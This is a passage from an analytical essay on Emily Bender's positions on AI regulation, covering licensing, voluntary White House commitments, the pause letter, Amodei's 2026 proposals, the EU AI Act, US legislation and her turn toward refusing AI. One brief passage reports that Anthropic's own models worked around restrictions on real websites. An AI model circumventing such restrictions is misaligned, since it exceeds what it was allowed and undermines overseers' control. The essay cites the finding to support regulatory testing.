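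R Street thus supports nearly the same arrangement as Bender, but for different reasons. It fears that an AI agency would come to regulate the whole economy, whereas Bender wants existing regulators to do more. Google also preferred existing regulators. According to CNBC, it told the government in June 2023 that a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology should advise them, instead of a "Department of AI" being created. OpenAI and Microsoft favoured a central regulator. Support from a large AI company therefore can't show that industry has captured a proposal, since Google shared Bender's preference for existing regulators.

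Altman's later conduct further complicates the regulatory capture explanation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government vetting before release would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) described him as worried that ill-considered rules might slow American AI down. If licensing had clearly benefited OpenAI, he would have had no reason to turn against it. Perhaps he asked for it in 2023 because doing so won goodwill when Congress was unlikely to pass anything. That reading supports Bender's narrower complaint that legislators let a company's chief executive impress them.

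Licensing also has defenders outside the industry. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares it with the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Before starting development, a company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be acceptably safe. The paper argues that this regime would survive a First Amendment challenge because companies could contest decisions through its procedures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes smaller steps. Companies would first have to notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps get approval, as is required for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments.

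The best reason for licensing is that a developer knows more about its model than any outsider and has little incentive to publish bad news. If it must satisfy a regulator before proceeding, it has to produce the evidence. Bender can hardly reject this reasoning, since she and Hanna would also put the burden of proof on companies.

Nobody has much experience with safety cases for general-purpose models, whereas aviation regulators can learn from a century of crashes. Before a training run, an AI regulator could examine only the company's plans and forecasts, because the model would not exist yet. That favours the gradual version, in which officials learn what good evidence looks like before they start refusing permission.

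### What seven companies promised the White House

Two months after Altman's testimony, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a weaker measure than licensing or legislation. The companies promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report what their systems could and couldn't do.

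"We really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies," Bender said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. She thought the agreement had "no teeth", and that its wording was vague because it reflected what the companies would accept. She pointed to the FTC, which had just begun investigating OpenAI, as a more effective regulator.

She also objected to the agreement's attention to whether models could "self-replicate". She thought this concern came from the belief that language models are a step towards a machine that takes over, rather than from "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected that Nvidia and IBM were missing from the list partly because they didn't play "that game so much". Both companies signed two months later, so that guess was probably wrong.

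The text of the July commitments supports her main criticism more strongly than her quotations do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they didn't cover GPT-4 or any other product already in use. They also left out two of the things Bender most wanted, watermarks for text and disclosure of training data. The companies agreed to develop watermarks only for sound and images.

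In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside party test its models, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 eventual signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

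The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. High scores are ambiguous too, because OpenAI might have tested its models even if it had made no commitments to the White House.

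This uncertainty is a serious fault in the agreement. Eighteen months after the first companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether they had kept their promises, and the government had set up no way to check. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. Bender would go further and replace them with law. The study supports her case, since a law can require companies to disclose the information the researchers could not find, but it doesn't show that the promises achieved nothing.

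### The pause letter

Bender had already declined to join a more drastic proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and many computer scientists signed the letter, which cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in support.

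On 31 March the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"), replied in a joint statement. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real media. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

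The four rejected both the letter's "fantasized" utopia and its apocalypse. They argued that such language makes people trust ChatGPT too much and blames the machine for what its makers do: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell separately complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

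The two sides' demands had more in common than their rhetoric did. Besides a pause, the letter called for audits, certification and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which fit Bender's programme. A legislator could have adopted those parts and ignored the talk of digital minds. But the pause itself suited her purposes poorly, because it would have left GPT-4 and every existing hiring or benefits system running as before.

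### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

AI companies have since taken up the idea of a slowdown. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January, which makes a bill more likely. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on the same day for strict limits.

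David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks opposes this kind of regulation in general. In September he said worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

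Two objections Bender raised in 2023 can be tested on Amodei's plan, whatever she thinks of it. Her complaint about companies shaping their own rules applies fully. By October a safety bill that Sacks described as "Anthropic-written" was circulating in Congress, and drafting a bill gives a company far more influence than a dinner does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he doesn't want the head of the leading company to set the pace.

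Bender's complaint about imaginary powers is much weaker now that Anthropic has reported that its own models worked around restrictions on real websites. A regulator has good reason to test what such models do when unsupervised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that AI's dangers depend to a large extent on what "the people who build it" choose to do, which is close to the first premise of Bender's argument.

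Whether the plan amounts to capture depends on its details. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft that treats a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. A model more than two years old is therefore well over the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross it too, and audits will be harder for them to afford than for Anthropic. Sacks has a point, although as a venture capitalist he has an interest in start-ups. Congress could meet the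 objection by raising the threshold regularly.

The waiting period is harder to classify. It would hold back the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to build with. But if every rival has to wait as well, a company that is ahead may stay ahead. Regulators would need an estimate of how the delay affects the gap between companies, and it shouldn't come from Anthropic.

The plan is also narrow. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals from Amodei and two other AI leaders and found that all three aimed at the small class of frontier models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm. An employer's résumé-ranking software isn't in that class, so Congress could adopt Amodei's entire plan without changing a rejected applicant's rights.

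## Her comments on European and American legislation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers résumé-ranking software. It mostly sorts systems by their use. It bans a few uses, such as "social scoring" of citizens and inferring employees' emotions at work, the latter with exceptions for medicine and safety. Systems used for hiring, credit scoring and much police work count as high-risk, so the companies behind them must test and document them and make sure a person can oversee them. Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training data.

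The high-risk duties for hiring, which would protect job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Bender on the AI Act

Bender has said little about what the Act contains. Her most direct comment is in *'Artificial Intelligence' Isn't a Tool*, an October 2025 interview with the Kurdish outlet Gulan. When Gulan asked her about global governance, with the Act as one example, she replied that AI isn't one thing, so it makes no sense to regulate "AI". She would start from existing rules and ask which rights need strengthening, chiefly privacy, environmental protection and workers' right to organise.

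Her objection applies to the Act's definition of AI. The definition covers machines that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to produce an output, which leaves out programs that only follow fixed rules. Such programs can do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, largely because it averaged their annual income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. A law about AI would probably not cover that arithmetic, but Bender's question about what someone is automating would still apply to it.

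Her objection applies much less to the Act's duties, which fall on the companies that supply and use the systems, as she wants. In Bender and Hanna's *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx*, a podcast episode from June 2024, Hanna spoke favourably of how the Act classifies systems by use. She contrasted this with rules based on the amount of computing, which she called a "doomer mechanism". The Act also has a rule of that kind, which presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the American draft bill.

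On 17 July 2025 Bender spoke to the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, an EU project against foreign interference. According to the European Parliament's *Generative AI and Democracy* (2025), the hearing was about how generative AI makes disinformation cheap to spread. The Parliament's page links to slides and briefs from another speaker, Victoire Rio, but to nothing written by Bender. Her *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs* page gives two timestamps in the recording, so she spoke at least twice.

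She discussed the same problem a month later on Technology and Security, a podcast hosted by Miah Hammond-Errey. Bender said she would "love regulation that required watermarking of all synthetic media". She didn't expect everyone to comply. She compared synthetic media to oil spills, where an earlier spill is no reason to ignore the next one. She also wanted a way to certify that a sensitive document is real and to record who is accountable for it.

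The AI Act already contains much of the watermarking rule. Companies that make generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception resembles the distinction Bender drew in her 2023 slides between raw output and vetted text. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also lists the Digital Services Act, the European Media Freedom Act and a directive on violence against women among the laws relevant to AI-enabled manipulation. So European practice is closer to Bender's preference for many specific laws than the AI Act's title suggests.

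Bender agrees less with European policy on industry. She told Gulan that countries should avoid sending money and data to multinational companies, giving the example of a health budget spent on a foreign machine "that pretends to be a doctor". European legislators also worry about dependence. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee questioned Anthropic about American control over access to the most advanced models, as White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. But the EU also wants to raise its own standing in AI, while Bender would rather countries spent their health budgets on health care.

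### Washington from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models and told the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on watermarking. Bender's list of press appearances includes articles about the order in MIT Technology Review and The Mercury News. She later criticised one result of the order, the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On the June 2024 podcast she supported money for NIST's work on testing and praised its earlier risk management framework, but she didn't want any of the money to go to the institute, whose work she called "safety nonsense". That was too dismissive, because a government that wants independent tests of AI models needs staff who can run them, whatever they believe about extinction.

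On the podcast, Bender and Hanna went section by section through a "roadmap" for AI policy that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues had published in May 2024, after their nine forums. The roadmap proposed $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Bender's reactions are her most detailed comments on any American proposal.

She thought the senators should have started with people's rights instead of innovation. They said they had consulted developers, deployers and users, and she pointed out that this leaves out the people on whom the systems are used. She wanted watermarks everywhere, not just on election material as they suggested. When they proposed to "evaluate whether there's a need" for transparency about training data, she answered, "There is." They also proposed to "consider developing legislation", and she said they had wasted a year in which they could have been developing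 it.

Bender approved of one sentence, which said that existing consumer and civil rights law must apply to AI. The senators then suggested that committees look for gaps in those laws, which she thought unnecessary. If a law requires transparency and the automation isn't transparent, she argued, "then the automation is not legal."

The senators wrote that the "varying degrees of autonomy" of AI products made it difficult to hold companies liable. Bender replied that the systems have no autonomy, because people choose whether to rely on them, and that companies are liable for whatever they automate. She conceded only that it might be unclear how to divide liability between a company and its users.

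At least one gap in the law does need attention, and Bender has commented on it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis told senators that he opposed excluding generative AI from that protection. Bender objected on social media that synthetic text represents "no one's communicative intent". If she is right, a chatbot's answer isn't a user's speech, and the company that produced it shouldn't get protection designed for hosting other people's words. A court might disagree, but Congress could settle the matter in a sentence, although Bender has said that this kind of gap-filling isn't needed.

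One of her worries proved well founded. The roadmap called for a report on federal laws that "affect the innovation of AI systems". Bender predicted that whoever wrote the report would look for every protection of privacy and civil liberties, and said, "We want that to get in the way." In July 2025 the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for a similar search. It directed officials to ask businesses which federal regulations hindered AI, and to review the FTC's orders and investigations for anything that unduly burdened innovation. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that Bender had praised.

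### States, provinces and preemption

With Congress inactive, most American AI legislation has come from the states, and a federal rule could override it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Preemption isn't one of Bender's main themes, but most of her demands count against it, because a federal ban on state rules would remove disclosure requirements without replacing them. Privacy is the difficult case for her. Her response to the roadmap's privacy section was "How about privacy laws, you cowards?", and she wanted a comprehensive federal law to come first. Two months earlier, leading members of both parties had circulated a draft of such a law, the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have overridden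 most state privacy laws. It didn't pass, and the dispute over preemption had helped stop a similar bill in 2022. Congress may never pass the privacy law Bender wants unless its supporters accept some preemption, and she hasn't said whether she would.

In April 2026 Bender also gave a radio interview about a plan by the Canadian province of British Columbia to restrict young people's use of chatbots. The plan fits her approach in that it concerns a particular product and the people it may hurt. But to keep out 14-year-olds, a company has to check every user's age, usually by collecting identity documents or scanning faces. Bender raised this kind of problem on the podcast in 2024, when she said that the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before Congress, would be "a bit of a privacy disaster". A legislature could reduce this privacy problem by regulating how companies design chatbots for everyone,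 which wouldn't require age checks.

### How two laws measure up to her demands

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is about as close as an American state has come to Bender's proposals on training data. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a 12-point summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. The table compares this law and the AI Act with her demands. The comparison is not Bender's own.

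| What Bender asks for | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of automation | Chatbots must be recognisable as AI; makers mark synthetic media; employers tell applicants about high-risk systems | Nothing |
| Information on training data | Public summary for general-purpose models | Public summary for generative AI |
| Information on performance | Makers of high-risk systems report accuracy to the customer, not the public | Nothing |
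| Accountability | Separate duties for makers and users of a system; fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Duty to publish; no penalty of its own |
| Recourse | Complaint to a regulator; explanation of some high-risk decisions; no compensation | Nothing |

The AI Act does better in every row except training data, where the two are roughly equal. Much of its advantage has yet to take effect, because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. The EU also abandoned a separate AI liability proposal in 2025, though a revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software.

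Neither law would produce a document as useful as Bender's data statement. None of California's 12 points covers who wrote the texts or who labelled them, the two facts that revealed the problem with the recruiters' scores in the invented Northfield example. AB 2013 wouldn't apply to Northfield anyway, because it covers generative AI and Northfield's software only ranks letters. California covers hiring in separate regulations, in force since October 2025, which explain how the state's existing law against employment discrimination applies to automated decisions. This is almost exactly the method Bender recommends, and it helps a rejected applicant more than AB 2013 does.

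### From regulating the technology to refusing it

In 2023 Bender mostly advised politicians on what to require of companies. Since then, she has increasingly spoken about declining to use their products at all. Her list of "presentations to policymakers" includes two events with members of Congress in 2023 and two appearances in Europe in 2025. One of the European appearances was a public lecture, *We do not have to accept AI (much less AGI) as inevitable in education*, at UNESCO's Digital Learning Week in Paris on 2 September 2025. *Centering Humanity in the Age of AI*, an account by the American education group KnowledgeWorks, reports that she argued that nobody can separate knowledge from the communities it belongs to.

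Bender made a fuller case in Seattle the following February. In her slides for *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she urges humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research. She argues that each refusal makes the next one easier, both for the person refusing and for others. She recommends that people who refuse also say what they value, such as authenticity, accountability and credit for artists. Anyone who dismisses those values then has to do so openly.

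By August 2026 Bender was arguing against the middle position that AI can be used ethically or responsibly. She and the journalist Decca Muldowney published *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* in Bender and Hanna's newsletter. Bender (2026) announced it as a guide to moving "towards firm 'AI' resistance". She had set out six objections in a thread that summer. In it she criticized people who dismiss the effects of data centres by pointing out that their critics eat meat and fly, and people who defend AI with scientific results from fields they don't know. She replied "How do you know?" to those who say that they, at least, use it carefully and check every output.

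Her emphasis has changed, but she has not given up on law. The watermarking remark and the Gulan interview both date from the same months as the UNESCO lecture. Her audiences have also changed, and it makes sense to tell professors what they can do themselves, since they cannot pass laws. Washington has also become a less promising place to ask for new rules.

Refusal and regulation sometimes support each other. In April 2026 Bender and Muldowney wrote a newsletter called *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you*, about software that listens to appointments and writes the notes. It begins with Bender's physical therapist raising the subject before a session. Patients can refuse only if somebody asks them. In Washington state, where Bender lives, recording a private conversation generally requires everyone's consent, so her right to refuse rests partly on an ordinary privacy law.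 Job applicants cannot refuse software if they don't know it is processing their letters.

Groups can also make refusal a rule. Teachers who signed *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) pledged not to support generative AI in education and called on institutions to respect that. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 reported that ProPublica journalists went on strike for 24 hours in April 2026 after managers wouldn't rule out AI-related layoffs. If they win a contract clause, it will also protect colleagues who could not have risked refusing alone.

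AI Humanist's *Emily Bender five ways to resist AI* (2026), a grateful but unconvinced response to the Seattle lecture, observes that Bender speaks with the security of a tenured professor, while most employees have to do what the boss says. This is a serious objection to advising individuals to refuse AI, but it is also a good argument for labour law, which Bender supports.

Some critics think refusal leaves the technology to the wrong people. Roblog's *My stance on AI* (2025) calls this a strategic error and argues that universities, libraries and charities should release models trained on ethically sourced data. Bender is closer to this position than her slogans suggest. She told Gulan that communities should control the data in their language and the technology built with it, and she named Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, as a good example. AI in Society (2026) warns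 that resistance in teaching will alienate students who need help using AI critically. Neither side has offered much evidence from classrooms on whether it does.

charity.wtf's *Make AI boring again* makes a broader claim, that nobody learns to govern a tool "by refusing to touch it". Taken literally, this is wrong about regulators. An inspector can test résumé software thoroughly without ever using it to hire anyone. But it does identify a risk for critics. Someone who stays away from the systems can easily go on believing an outdated account of what they do, and Bender's claim that chatbots are right only by chance shows how that can happen.

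In her thread, Bender suggests that scientists stop calling their tools "AI" so that they no longer have to defend everything else sold under that name. This works for the protein-folding programs that she describes in her Seattle slides as useful to biologists, because those are separate systems built on carefully constructed data. It doesn't work for the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model of the kind she wants people to refuse. The mathematicians involved can answer her question about how they know the output is right, since Lean checks every step, but they have no equally good answer to her worry about losing their own skills.

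Firm resistance also fits awkwardly with some of her own proposals. In 2023 she endorsed a certification process, which makes sense only if some uses can pass and would require officials to define responsible use. Yet in July 2026, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 presented "harm reduction" and "responsible use" as new forms of AI boosterism. Bender could reconcile the two positions by treating them as answers to different questions. A teacher may decide that no chatbot belongs in her classroom, while a regulator sets conditions to protect students at schools that buy one anyway.
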